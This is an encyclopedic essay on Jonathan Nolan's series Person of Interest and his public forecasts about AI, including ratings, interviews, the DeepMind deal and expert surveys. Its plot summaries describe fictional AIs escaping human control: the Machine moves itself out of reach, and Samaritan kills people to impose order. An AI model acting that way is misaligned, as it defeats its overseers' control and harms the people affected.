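# Jonathan Nolan on AI risk and the reputation of Person of Interest

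## The series, its two machines and the people who made it

*Person of Interest* is an American television drama that aired on CBS from September 2011 to June 2016. Jonathan Nolan, who had written the Batman film *The Dark Knight* with his brother Christopher, created the series and ran it with Greg Plageman. It began as a crime show about two men in New York who get advance warning of murders from a secret government computer. Over five seasons it became a story about two rival artificial intelligences, though Nolan maintains that AI was the subject from the start.

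Nolan and Plageman talked about AI in interviews during the run, and Nolan has continued to do so. They made forecasts, described dangers and explained why their two machines behave as they do. The series' admirers include people who study AI as a danger to humanity, technology journalists and science-fiction critics. Nolan said in Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) that people now talk to him about this series more than about almost anything else he has made.

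### The premise

Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, built the Machine for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. As he tells it in the first episode, the government had given itself the power to read every email and listen to every cell phone, and needed something that could pick terrorists out of the general population before they acted. The Machine did that, but it also predicted ordinary crimes, so Finch taught it to sort events into two lists. Events that would cause massive loss of life were "relevant" and went to the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI. The rest were "irrelevant", and the Machine erased them every night at midnight.

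The second list came to trouble Finch. According to the fan transcript in Person of Interest Wiki's *Pilot*, he had built a back door into the system because he thought an off switch might be useful, and he now uses it to receive the irrelevant cases. He receives only a social security number, the nine digits the US government uses to identify a person. He can look up whose number it is, but he can't tell what crime is coming, when it will happen, or whether the person will be the perpetrator or the victim.

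In the first case, Finch and his new employee, John Reese, misread the number. It belongs to Diane Hansen, a prosecutor with many dangerous enemies, and they spend most of the episode protecting her because they assume she is the intended victim. Then Reese overhears her ordering a colleague's murder. She runs a ring of corrupt police officers, and the Machine had correctly picked her out because she was about to have someone killed.

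Finch's own reason for the limited channel is secrecy, since he would lose access if anyone discovered it. Nolan gave a broader reason in October 2013, when Esposito, in *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, asked him why the Machine works as it does. He had based much of the mechanism on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining programme under the retired admiral John Poindexter, and had asked himself how anyone could build such a thing conscientiously and stop officials from using it against political rivals or sorting Americans by their opinions. The simplest solution seemed to be a black box, a system that takes in everything and gives out only the answer. Nolan compared it to Gmail, whose users accept that a machine reads their messages because Google promises that no human will. He admitted that the bare number is convenient for a weekly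 mystery, but it is also a safety measure, and the later seasons show what happens when someone builds an AI without it.

### The characters

Finch (Michael Emerson) built the Machine but fears it more than anyone else does, and he limits what it can do and tell people. Reese (Jim Caviezel) is a former CIA officer, presumed dead and drinking himself to death, whom Finch hires to do the physical work of following people and stopping crimes. Root (Amy Acker) is a hacker who reveres the Machine and wants it free of Finch's limits. She starts as a villain and ends as the person through whom the Machine speaks. John Greer, a former British intelligence officer, runs the private company Decima Technologies and believes that an AI should govern humanity.

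The other main characters are the New York detectives Joss Carter (Taraji P. Henson) and Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman), and Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi), a government assassin who used to act on the Machine's "relevant" numbers without knowing where they came from.

In TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses Reflect on the Drama’s Journey*, Nolan described Root as "transhumanist", meaning that she wants minds to move beyond their present human limits. She matters to the later argument about the series because she is its most sympathetic advocate for a powerful AI. Finch argues against her for most of four seasons, and neither wins outright.

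### From weekly cases to two AIs

*What follows gives away the plot, including the ending.*

The first season is largely a procedural, with a new, self-contained case in each episode. The Machine supplies a number and Finch and Reese work out what it means, while a slower story about organised crime and police corruption continues across episodes. In the second season, Decima tries to gain control of the Machine, but it turns out that the Machine has had itself moved to a secret location so that people can't interfere with it. From then on it is plainly a character with its own purposes.

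Samaritan, the rival AI, appears in the third season. An old university friend of Finch's had started building it at the NSA, but Congress closed the project once the Machine was finished. Greer steals a surviving copy. He needs the government's surveillance feeds to run it, so he secretly builds up a violent anti-surveillance group and stages a terrorist attack in its name, and frightened officials give him the feeds.

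The two systems have much the same powers of observation but differ in what their makers allow. Finch closed the Machine off so that the government cannot question it freely or aim it at a person of its choosing. Samaritan is an open system, which its operators can direct at specific targets. It lacks the precautions Finch built into the Machine, and it will remove people before they disrupt law and order. In the fourth season, Finch's team lives in hiding while Samaritan starts reshaping society to reduce human violence, killing people where that seems useful. The two AIs meet once, through human go-betweens, and disagree about whether people do better with free will or under firm guidance.

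The publicity for the series changed along with it. Warner Bros.'s *Person of Interest*, a summary from when Carter was still in the story, describes Finch as inventing "a program" and never mentions artificial intelligence. CBS's *Person of Interest* (2016), press material for the last season, describes a "malevolent artificial intelligence" backed by the full power of the US government, and a Machine reduced to a few lines of source code in a briefcase. "Malevolent" is the publicists' description of Samaritan. Greer sees it as a remedy for humanity's problems, and it is alarming largely because it pursues order, which many people want.

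CBS resisted the second AI, Samaritan. Nolan told TV Insider that the discussions "got a little contentious with Samaritan" because the network could accept one invisible, all-knowing character but balked at two. Plageman added that Samaritan stayed a whole season longer than CBS wanted. Executives had apparently expected the story to run its course, but Nolan replied that a writer cannot introduce an all-seeing enemy and then discard it.

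In the fifth season, the team rebuilds the Machine, and Finch finally releases Ice-9, a computer virus that can destroy Samaritan but will also destroy the Machine and damage computer networks across the world. A copy of Samaritan tries to escape by satellite. Finch plans to die on the rooftop where a hijacked missile will cut off the copy's transmission, but Reese has secretly arranged for the Machine to send Finch to the wrong building, and Reese dies in his place. A copy of the Machine survives and calls Shaw in the last scene.

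Accounts differ slightly on why Reese dies, but the difference affects the meaning of the ending. According to Semafor, he gives his life to save the Machine, an AI. Plageman said in TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets* that Reese does it to save his friend Finch, which is what Finch had in effect hired him to do.

### Jonathan Nolan and Greg Plageman

Nolan was born in London in 1976 and grew up there and in Chicago. Friends and colleagues call him Jonah, and some interviews use that name. He wrote the short story behind the film *Memento* and worked on the screenplays of *The Prestige*, *The Dark Knight*, *The Dark Knight Rises* and *Interstellar*, all of which his older brother directed. He then made *Westworld* for HBO with his wife, Lisa Joy. He told Esposito that surveillance had interested him since his childhood in England, where closed-circuit cameras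 were already common.

Plageman had previously written for the police dramas *NYPD Blue* and *Cold Case*. He and Nolan gave many of their interviews together and often completed each other's points about AI, so readers sometimes remember Plageman's views as Nolan's. Dialogue about AI is also weak evidence of what Nolan believes, because the scripts had many authors. Nolan has a writing credit on nine of the 103 episodes, and he told TVLine that Plageman and Denise Thé, also a *Cold Case* veteran, led the final season's writing staff.

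A more common confusion is between Jonathan and his brother Christopher, who directed *Oppenheimer* (2023), about the physicist who led the scientific work on the first atomic bomb. Christopher spoke about AI while promoting the film. Jonathan has no credit on it, but he had compared AI with the bomb in interviews years earlier, so a remark by "Nolan" on the subject could easily come from either man. Their uncle, the actor John Nolan, adds to the confusion because he played Greer.

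### Broadcast, audience and cancellation

The series began as a large popular success. In the 2012–13 season it was the fifth most watched programme on American television, behind *NCIS*, Sunday night football, *The Big Bang Theory* and *NCIS: Los Angeles*. It averaged 16.2 million viewers, including those who watched recordings within seven days, according to Schneider's *America's Most Watched*. The audience then shrank. The figures below for each season's first episode exclude later viewing of recordings, so they are lower than Schneider's average.

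| Season | First and last broadcast | Episodes | Viewers of first episode | Rank for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2011 – May 2012 | 23 | 13.3 million | 13th |
| 2 | September 2012 – May 2013 | 22 | 14.3 million | 5th |
| 3 | September 2013 – May 2014 | 23 | 12.4 million | 8th |
| 4 | September 2014 – May 2015 | 22 | 10.6 million | 21st |
| 5 | May 2016 – June 2016 | 13 | 7.4 million | – |

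The series moved from Thursdays to Tuesdays in 2013, before Samaritan appeared, and the episodes most concerned with AI had the smallest audiences of the run. Semafor therefore exaggerated slightly when it wrote that more than ten million people got a tutorial in AI on CBS's Thursday nights between 2011 and 2016.

CBS confirmed in March 2016 that the fifth season would be the last. The news probably surprised few people, since the network had left the series off its original 2015–16 schedule, ordered only 13 episodes, and just announced plans to broadcast them mostly two a week, as TVLine's *Person Of Interest Officially Cancelled* noted. In a farewell statement, Nolan and Plageman called their show a "subversive little paranoia-inducing cyberpunk-thriller" and thanked the network and the fans.

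CBS's stated reason was that Warner Bros. owned the series, so CBS had to share the profits. Les Moonves, then the network's chief executive, told an investors' conference that May that CBS had only broken even on it. According to *CBS CEO*, a report of his talk by the trade association MESA, he compared the series with *Elementary*, a detective drama that CBS owned outright and that had earned the company about $80 million in the previous year. CBS renewed *Elementary*. Streaming services had become eager to buy old programmes, and the money went to the programmes' owners.

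Fisher (2026), in *Person Of Interest*, accepts this explanation but wrongly adds that CBS ended the series while its ratings were "still hot". The fifth season opened to about half the audience of the second. Still, ownership probably mattered a good deal, since CBS kept *Elementary*, which had drawn 13 million viewers in 2012–13, three million fewer than *Person of Interest*. The cut also shaped the ending. Nolan told TVLine that he would have liked more time with Finch in a "darker, more dangerous place", meaning after the cautious inventor has decided to use the virus.

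### Four terms

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. By Nolan's reasoning, the Machine has to meet that standard, since he told Esposito that a system able to deduce a person's motives would need to be at least as smart as a person. In 2013 he considered this the only part of the premise that was still science fiction.

**Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than any human. The showrunners also call it ASI, for artificial superintelligence. People disagree about whether, and how quickly, AGI would lead to superintelligence, so a forecast about AGI is not necessarily a forecast about superintelligence.

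An **existential risk** is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Samaritan fits the second part of this definition. It has no plan to exterminate people, but a world under its permanent control, where most people were still alive but nobody could change course, would ordinarily count as an existential catastrophe.

The **singularity** is the idea, popularised by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that machine intelligence will bring a sudden and irreversible break in history. Kurzweil looks forward to it, but others use the word for something they fear. People can also worry about existential risk without expecting a singularity, since humans might lose control of their affairs slowly.

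## 2005 to 2013: from an unmade film to a crime show with an AI inside it

By his own account, Jonathan Nolan was writing about artificial intelligence well before he worked in television. In 2005 he wrote a script for Warner Bros. with an AI villain, but the studio never made the film. He gave Semafor a later start date, 2006, when he began writing *Interstellar*, a film about astronauts looking for a new home for humanity. By then he had turned against the idea of the AI as villain.

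The model for the treacherous computer was HAL, which kills most of a spaceship's crew in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Nolan loves that film, but he thought the idea had become a cliché because audiences now expect the ship's computer to turn on the crew. He therefore made the robots of *Interstellar* loyal, brave and consistent, "the best of us", so that viewers would feel differently about them. Viewers' feelings about the Machine later changed in a similar way, since it seems sinister at first but by the end they want to save it.

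### Batman's phone network

*Interstellar* took years to develop. In the meantime, Nolan pitched a television series to the producer J.J. Abrams, based on an idea he had developed while writing *The Dark Knight*. In that film, Batman taps the mobile phones of an entire city to find the Joker. His colleague Lucius Fox objects that this is too much power for one person and destroys the system after it locates the Joker.

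Nolan told Semafor that he had understood at the time that such a system would need neural networks to process so much data. A neural network is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The Batman films had no room for this point, and little room for ordinary crime, because Batman was always fighting the next super-villain. So for CBS, Nolan split the character into a reclusive billionaire and a damaged vigilante and gave them a new case each week.

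Nolan's remark about neural networks dates from 2025, when they were widely known. In the mid-2000s only a minority of AI researchers were interested in them, and their great successes began only around 2012. Nolan may have been unusually well informed, or he may have been putting an old intuition into newer words. When Esposito asked him in October 2013 how he had come up with Batman's system, he didn't mention neural networks. He talked about phones, which people treat as "little servants" while the devices record where they are and how fast they are moving, and about comic books in which Batman spies on his own allies. He also said that the film had barely explored how responsible someone would feel for such a system if he had built it for a single good purpose, which is roughly Finch's situation.

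In other interviews from the period, Nolan traced the series to security cameras. He often said he had grown up with them in England. In World Screen's *Exclusive Interview*, from about 2014, he said that even as a small child he understood there were more cameras than people to watch them, and he wondered about everything they recorded that nobody saw. If anyone was watching, he said, they were looking for terrorists and would pass over a kidnapping. He also told TV Insider about living in a New York high-rise in 2000 and 2001 and looking at the lit windows across from him, each with its own story. He said that viewers of the series meet people in the same way, through a Machine that knows everybody's secrets.

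These accounts are compatible with the one about neural networks, because if there are too many cameras for people to watch, a machine has to watch them and understand what it sees. But in the older interviews Nolan started from the cameras and the lives they recorded, and he said much less about the intelligence that would interpret the footage.

### Selling the series in 2011

The first announcements barely mentioned a machine. When CBS ordered the pilot, Ross described it in TV Guide as a crime drama about a former CIA hit man and a scientist who prevent crimes before they happen. The programme for Comic-Con (2011), the fan convention in San Diego, called it a "thought-provoking crime action-drama" and a procedural. After the convention panel, the science-fiction site io9 reported that the show's billionaire had created a nationwide surveillance program.

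Nolan himself said more about the technology, but he presented it as something that already existed. At that summer's press tour, where the American networks show their new series to critics, he told Collider that the idea began with "irrelevant information" that fell out of the national security system and that nobody would hear unless they were listening for it. He pointed out that a phone is a location tracker and that the government can use it as a live microphone. For that reason, he said, this was "not really a science fiction show" but "more science fact". He also planned to use small digital cameras so that the audience would seem to be spying on the actors.

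A reporter at the same event found the machine so hard to believe that he suggested the show never discuss its workings again after the pilot. "I'm afraid you're going to be disappointed," Nolan replied, according to TVLine's *Fall TV Mystery Solved! Person Of Interest Will Explain How Its Crime-Predicting Gizmo Works*. He said he was fascinated by the machine and how Finch had built it, and that the series would explain it gradually.

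That autumn io9 asked him why Finch uses a technology that Batman rejects. Nolan answered, in Gizmodo's *Jonathan Nolan tells us why Person of Interest embraces the surveillance technology Batman rejected*, that he had written the Batman material in 2005 and that in the six years since, mass surveillance had gone "from a novelty to a given". Finch had built the system and couldn't take it back. Nolan had struggled to find Finch's voice until his wife, Lisa Joy, tired of hearing about the loss of privacy, told him to make Finch talk the way Nolan did. Designers of several real surveillance systems had concluded that the best way to protect privacy was to track people by number, so Nolan used social security numbers, which every American already had.

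Nolan never used the words "artificial intelligence" in that interview, but he came close to the subject. He said that Finch has only a thin thread connecting him to his creation, and that otherwise this is "a Frankenstein story and he can't turn it off". Then he corrected himself, because the audience didn't yet know whether Finch could turn it on or off. People who worry about AI often ask whether its makers could still switch it off, and Nolan raised that question in the series' first months, during a conversation about Batman and privacy.

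Other early interviews contain nothing comparable. In August 2011 he talked about how television differs from film in the Los Angeles Times' *'Dark Knight's' Jonathan Nolan takes his tales to TV* (2011), which called the series a conspiracy thriller. *Jonathan Nolan Peels Back the Mystery that is PERSON OF INTEREST* (Vogt, 2011) reported a group interview from the first weeks of the run about casting, hidden clues and the appeal of superheroes. Viewers had much the same impression of the show. In its review of the pilot, Gizmodo hoped for a long conspiracy plot about government surveillance and the people who subvert it. The pilot's script encouraged this, since Finch describes what the Machine can perceive, "watching us with 10,000 eyes, listening with a million ears" (Person of Interest Wiki), but not what it might want.

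### The Machine becomes a character

In TVLine's *Fall TV Preview* (2012), published just before the second season, Nolan called the Machine a "fifth character", after Reese, Finch, Carter and Fusco, and a "silent partner" of the heroes. It had not dealt directly with Reese in the first season, but was now contacting him. Nolan said the coming episodes would explore what Finch had really built, how people could communicate with it, and "what does it want?"

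By the end of that season, Nolan was openly treating the Machine as a mind. Asked in May 2013 how it felt about Finch, who had tried to stop it from developing, he said that a "newly sentient" being might have mixed emotions towards its "creator and captor". Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's Nolan*, which published the interview, called the series "stealth scifi". According to BuddyTV's summary, Nolan told reporters at Comic-Con in July that Finch was in effect the Machine's parent because he had created a life, and that the third season would explore what it became.

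### Snowden and Kurzweil

Between those two conversations, in June 2013, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's mass surveillance, including details of PRISM, a programme for obtaining people's communications from internet companies. Nolan told Esposito that he had reacted with "jubilation and horror", because the writers had been right. He added that careful newspaper readers already knew most of it, since William Binney, a former NSA employee, had been talking about it publicly for years.

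He was more alarmed by how little people seemed to mind. Plageman thought convenience had dulled the public's capacity for outrage, and admitted that he had tried more private ways of browsing the web and found them slow. Nolan worried especially about storage. People might trust President Obama with their emails, but the government could keep those emails until someone nobody had yet heard of was president. He also rejected the suggestion that the series defended mass surveillance. He said it took surveillance for granted and explored what to do with all the other information that such a system collects.

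The leaks created a practical problem for the showrunners because their science fiction had become news. In 2013, Nolan said that since reality had caught up with them, they would push the third season further into "that science-fiction space". The Paley Center, a museum of television and radio, quoted him in its announcement of an event with the cast. Similarly, Plageman recalled in an article reposted as Robohub's *'Person of Interest' Season 4 will tackle big questions about AI* (2014) that people used to ask whether the surveillance in the series was real, but now everyone knew it was.

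The showrunners had chosen to turn Person of Interest from a surveillance drama into an AI drama before the Snowden leaks. Nolan had called the Machine a character nine months earlier, and the second season had already ended with the Machine free of human control. The leaks probably made the showrunners less interested in explaining surveillance and more willing to move on from it.

Two interviews from October 2013 show how differently Nolan could present the series within a single month. Esposito was interviewing him for Smithsonian magazine ahead of a symposium on surveillance, and most of the conversation was about privacy. AI came up as "another science fiction component" for the second half of the season, and Nolan said that a machine as smart as a human was still a long way off. (By the following May he expected one within five to ten years.)

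The other interview, Press and Appearances' *Executive Producers Jonah Nolan and Greg Plageman Talk Person of Interest* (2013), began with a question about whether viewers would learn the Machine's plan. Nolan replied, "You're talking about a higher order intelligence." He had been reading Ray Kurzweil's books on intelligent machines, and he remembered their argument that by the time you realized you had built something as smart as yourself, it would probably already be twice as smart.

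Nolan connected this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If a machine's intelligence doubled at the same rate, and its builders needed two years to confirm that it had matched theirs, it would be twice as intelligent as they were by the time they finished checking. The assumption about doubling is weak, because twice as many transistors do not make a machine twice as intelligent, and there is no agreed unit for measuring intelligence. But the argument holds without exact doubling, because if a system improves faster than people can test it, their results are out of date when they get them.

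Nolan didn't accept everything Kurzweil wrote, and called some of his leaps "highly speculative". But he thought the Machine was probably much smarter than its writers, which made it hard to write for. They imagined that its plan would have several parts and change with events. The plan could also fail, since the Machine was "one of our characters" and the show was supposed to be unpredictable.

### Was it always about AI?

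In May 2014, just after Samaritan came online in the third-season finale, Nolan told io9 that the show "has always been about AI". He recalled that very early in development, someone had asked whether the series ever had to explain where the numbers came from, and whether viewers even needed to know there was a machine. Plageman had firmly replied that viewers had to understand the show was about AI.

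The story appeared in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include A.I.*, but the headline overstates what Nolan described, which was one question from an unnamed person and one firm answer. In 2016 he told TV Insider that he and Plageman had been "upfront from the beginning" with CBS that the show was about AI, and that the network had been very supportive. Both accounts can be true, since an executive who knew about the AI might still have wondered whether a crime audience needed to hear about it.

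When Nolan recalled this conversation, at least three years had passed and AI had just taken over the plot. Plageman took part in the same interview, which makes the story a little more credible. It also has some support from 2011, when the reporter at the press tour made a similar suggestion and Nolan immediately rejected it. That exchange shows that he wanted the machine to matter from the start, but he promised only to explain how Finch had built it, so the exchange can't confirm that Plageman used the word "AI".

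The best evidence on the other side comes from io9 itself. In January 2014, four months before Nolan made his claim, Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is* said that at the launch he and Plageman had "shied away" from describing the Machine as a character. They had presented it as little more than an advanced version of the surveillance tools the government already used. This was also a recollection, but the 2011 interviews support it. The reluctance lasted about a year at most, given what Nolan told TVLine in September 2012.

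Even so, Nolan's early silence about AI doesn't prove that the AI story was a later invention. He had said that he would reveal the machine gradually, and he could hardly tell reporters in advance that it would turn out to have a mind. He was also selling a crime show to CBS viewers, and he changed his description to suit his audience. In 2011 he said the show was not really science fiction, but in about 2013 he told the British film site HeyUGuys that it was "unabashedly, unashamedly sci-fi". He made his remark about AI to a science-fiction site, so it deserves the same caution as the others.

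The first episode is better evidence for Nolan's account than his memory is, since its premise already depends on a machine that can work out what people intend. It is much less clear how much of the later story he had planned. In The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world* (2016), he denied that the show had ever changed and listed the surveillance state, big data and AI among the ideas he had wanted to explore from the beginning. He also said the larger story grew episode by episode as the writers added to it and became more confident.

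"Always about AI" is therefore a fair description of the premise, but it is misleading about the first season and about how Nolan presented it at the time. He was more exact in June 2016, when Fowler and Goldman (2016) interviewed him for the entertainment site IGN after the finale. He said the conversation in the beginning was "all about the state of surveillance", and that AI came "back to the forefront" only after reality had caught up.

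## 2014 to 2016: forecasts, the corporate race and the comparison with the atomic bomb

In October 2013 Nolan still thought a machine as smart as a human was a long way off. During 2014 he began to say one would probably exist within ten years, and that rich technology companies were competing to build it. Plageman compared the competition with the making of the atomic bomb.

They made four claims, often without distinguishing between them: that AGI would arrive by a certain date, that private companies were racing to build it, that much of the work was secret, and that the result could be a catastrophe. The evidence for these claims was very uneven. Newspapers reported the race, but the date rested mostly on what people in the industry had told Nolan.

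### Nolan's dates

Nolan made his best-known forecast in 2014, when he told Kate Aurthur of BuzzFeed that he was "pretty confident" AGI would emerge in the next ten years. He told her to forget the show, because a real arms race was going on. Governments had paid for the AIs in the series, he said, but in reality private corporations were trying to build a machine about as intelligent as a human, which they could then industrialise and put to specific uses. He cited "friends and sources within Silicon Valley" and described a headlong race between a couple of very rich people.

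In May 2014 Nolan gave io9 a wider range, saying that he and Plageman expected "some form of AGI or some roughly human-like form of intelligence" in five to ten years, "potentially within the run of the show", according to Gizmodo. He added that they would be delighted, as long as it didn't enslave everyone immediately. The series had just finished its third season, so it would have had to run for eight years even if AGI took only five.

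Nolan never said how his sources had reached these dates, and he named no test for whether AGI had arrived. "Some form of AGI" is also a looser target than a machine as intelligent as a human. His reading can't explain the dates either. He had told Press and Appearances in October 2013 how much Ray Kurzweil's books had struck him, though he considered Kurzweil's leaps speculative. But Kurzweil didn't expect human-level AI until 2029, later than the dates Nolan gave.

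### Page, Zuckerberg and DeepMind

Nolan told io9 that the very rich people were Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who were both putting an "enormous amount of money" into AI.

There was good public evidence for this, since the two men whom Nolan named in May had recently wanted the same AI company. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded about three years earlier. Google confirmed the purchase but not the price. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, cited a report by the technology site Re/code that the price was $400 million and that Page had led the deal himself. Silicon Republic's *Google acquires AI start-up DeepMind Technologies for US$500m* (2014) gave a higher figure and said that Google had beaten Facebook to the company.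 Facebook had also tried to buy DeepMind in 2012, but that deal fell through, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*.

DeepMind also had the kind of ambition that Nolan described. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) quoted its single-page website, which said the company was building "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". Most AI companies at the time were working on a single task, such as recognising speech.

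The evidence about Facebook's aims is weaker. AFP noted that Facebook had set up an AI centre with New York University in 2013 to make use of the social network's huge store of data, but a company might do that to sort photographs and sell advertisements. Re/code described Google's purchase as largely a way of hiring talented people. Google and Facebook could compete fiercely for the same few researchers without both trying to build a machine as intelligent as a human.

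The DeepMind deal probably changed how the showrunners talked about Silicon Valley. When they discussed it at length with io9 earlier in January, they focused on data. Nolan told Gizmodo that Zuckerberg knew more about people than most intelligence agencies did. To show how much easier spying had become, he said that Raúl Castro had once needed to recruit a million people for his spy network in Cuba, and that in twenty years a tiny start-up like the traffic app Waze would be able to gather transformative amounts of information. The villain Greer, who runs Decima, was partly a composite of such companies. Four months later, Nolan described Zuckerberg as someone trying to build an AI.

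He repeated the claim in 2016, when he told Gizmodo Australia that Zuckerberg and Page were in an "arms race" and weren't really stopping to think about what an artificial mind that powerful might do. The claim was out of date by then, because there were more than two serious competitors. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly out of worry about Google's lead. The claim was also a little unfair to Google, since DeepMind's founders had reportedly insisted on an ethics board as part of the sale.

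### "The company that will destroy the world"

Nolan's harshest remark about Facebook, also from 2016, came in an answer about fictional villains and is easy to mistake for a forecast. The A.V. Club had asked whether viewers would support Samaritan if the series had followed Samaritan's team from the beginning. Nolan said he liked villains with a plan and a point of view, and that Samaritan's employees believed in what they were doing. Likewise, he was sure people at Facebook didn't think they were working for "the company that will destroy the world. But, you know, they are." He said everyone gets through the day by rationalizing their own existence.

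The headline presented this as a suspicion that both producers shared, but Plageman had replied by talking about Vladimir Putin's control of the Russian media and how it changed ordinary Russians' view of the West. Nolan was using a joke to make a point about how decent people come to work for harmful organisations.

He did have a serious complaint about Facebook, but it was about false information and had little to do with AGI. When io9 asked that spring whether Facebook was the real villain of the series, he laughed and said, "I think we've been saying that for about five years." In the first episode of the last season, Samaritan sends lies to the phones of strangers on a train, who then turn on Root. Plageman compared this to a Russian hoax from 2014 about an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana, and said most people now got their news from Facebook, which tailored it to them.

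### Plageman at Comic-Con

Plageman gave the fullest version of the bomb comparison at Comic-Con in July 2014. He appeared on a panel there on July 26, and Give Me My Remote's live blog, *PERSON OF INTEREST at Comic-Con* (2014), recorded him saying that the next season was "about war" between two artificial intelligences. According to BuddyTV, he told reporters that the season's subject was "what we perceive to be the biggest existential risk since the Manhattan Project", the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

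Nolan explained himself at more length to Dave Maass, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The interview, *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, appeared on the day the fourth season began. Plageman, his fellow showrunner, said that the Snowden leaks had left the show in need of a new question, and that the most interesting one was AI.

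Nolan said the closest thing to the present situation was the race to build the atomic bomb, which he called the greatest existential risk the world had ever faced. But now, he said, governments were not the only ones racing. Besides DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, there were "a bunch of billionaires in their 30s" buying up all the AI companies. He told Maass to look up DeepMind and said nobody really knew what was going on there.

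Plageman and Nolan disagreed slightly about who was in the race. Nolan had told BuzzFeed that it was between corporations, not governments. Plageman thought governments were competing too and listed Israel, the United States and Russia, but he gave no evidence for their programmes. He was also slightly wrong about the billionaires' ages, since Zuckerberg had just turned 30 but Page was 41.

Plageman told Maass why he called AI "the next great existential risk". Finch believed that his machine cared about people, he said, and he asked what would happen if somebody built one that didn't. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that anyone was likely to build such a machine, or that it would be powerful enough to endanger everybody.

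Plageman sounded surer about the timing. In August he told Vogt (2014), in *PERSON OF INTEREST Scoop*, that he answered people who asked whether the series' AI was real with "Ask the boys at Google." He had recently visited the company and found it "pretty eye-opening", but he didn't say what he had seen. In September, in the interview that Robohub reposted, he called AI "clearly imminent" but still "a little bit under the table".

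### The claim of secrecy

Both men suspected that the most important work was hidden. Nolan told BuzzFeed that AGI might arrive without anyone knowing, which was the premise of the series. He developed the idea in Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet* in January 2015, saying that Mountain View, the California town where Google is based, was full of "black box" companies that were funded by venture capital and told nobody what they were doing. He was convinced that all of them were working on machine intelligence, and said Google had bought many of them. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were then warning in public about the dangers of AI, and Nolan liked to respond with a game of asking, "What if it already happened?"

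DeepMind was fairly secretive. Its website had only one page, and Re/code called the company "secretive." But in December 2013, a month before the sale, its researchers published a paper about a program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. Anyone who followed Plageman's advice to look the company up could have read it.

Nolan's claim about Mountain View is harder to accept. A company's secrecy can't be evidence that it is working on AI, because new companies often keep quiet about ordinary products so that competitors won't copy them. And nothing could count against the suggestion that a hidden AI already existed, since an AI that hid well would leave nothing to find. Nolan did call it a game, and it was a very good premise for a thriller.

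### The people they talked to

Nolan had relied on the physicist Kip Thorne for *Interstellar*, and he looked for equally good advisers on AI. According to Semafor's interview with him, he later credited Musk, Hassabis and Suleyman, along with a strong writers' room, for technical details in the series that came to look prescient. Albergotti (2025), introducing the interview in Semafor's technology newsletter, wrote that Nolan had "spent time with" all three. Neither account dates these meetings, and Hassabis and Suleyman worked in London, not Silicon Valley, so it isn't certain that these were the "friends and sources" behind the ten-year forecast.

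If they were his sources, he was very close to the race he described. Musk had invested in DeepMind, and Hassabis and Suleyman had sold it to Google. (Silicon Republic listed Musk among the investors but wrongly called the venture capital firm Founders Fund his. It was Peter Thiel's.) All three knew far more about the companies' plans than a television writer could have learned from the news. But they had also invested money or careers in general AI, and people who do that tend to expect it sooner than their colleagues do. Because all three were connected with DeepMind, their agreement would also have been weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers.

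The showrunners had other advisers. Nolan mentioned a dinner with an unnamed Nobel Prize winner who thought that AI would be as messy as human intelligence. He had also read the books of Kurzweil, who had worked at Google since 2012. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro recalled in *Person of Interest DVD* (2014) that he had discussed the future of AI with both showrunners for the third season's DVD. Plageman told the Comic-Con audience that one of the writers was a former interrogator and pilot. The actor Michael Emerson told Maass that the showrunners had given him a book about a huge surveillance system that the government had built around 2000 and then shelved over worries about spying on Americans. It had turned out not to be fiction, and he hoped that nobody would one day say the same about "a world-dominating artificial intelligence".

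In none of these interviews did Nolan or Plageman mention a sceptic about AGI, although there were plenty of them in 2014.

### What AI researchers expected

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent experts a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 asking when they expected machines to match people. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the full results, which are a good guide to what experts thought shortly before Nolan began giving dates.

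Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the term AGI because it might put some researchers off. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They also estimated how likely it was that the long-run effect on humanity would be an existential catastrophe. The years in the table are medians among respondents who gave a year, and the last column gives averages.

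| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
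| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

Nolan was "pretty confident" in his ten-year forecast, which ended in 2024. The typical highly cited researcher saw a one in ten chance by that year. The range he gave io9 began in 2019, before every group's 10% date. His forecast was also much earlier than the one from people at the AGI conferences, who had chosen to work on the subject and still put the 50% mark at 2040.

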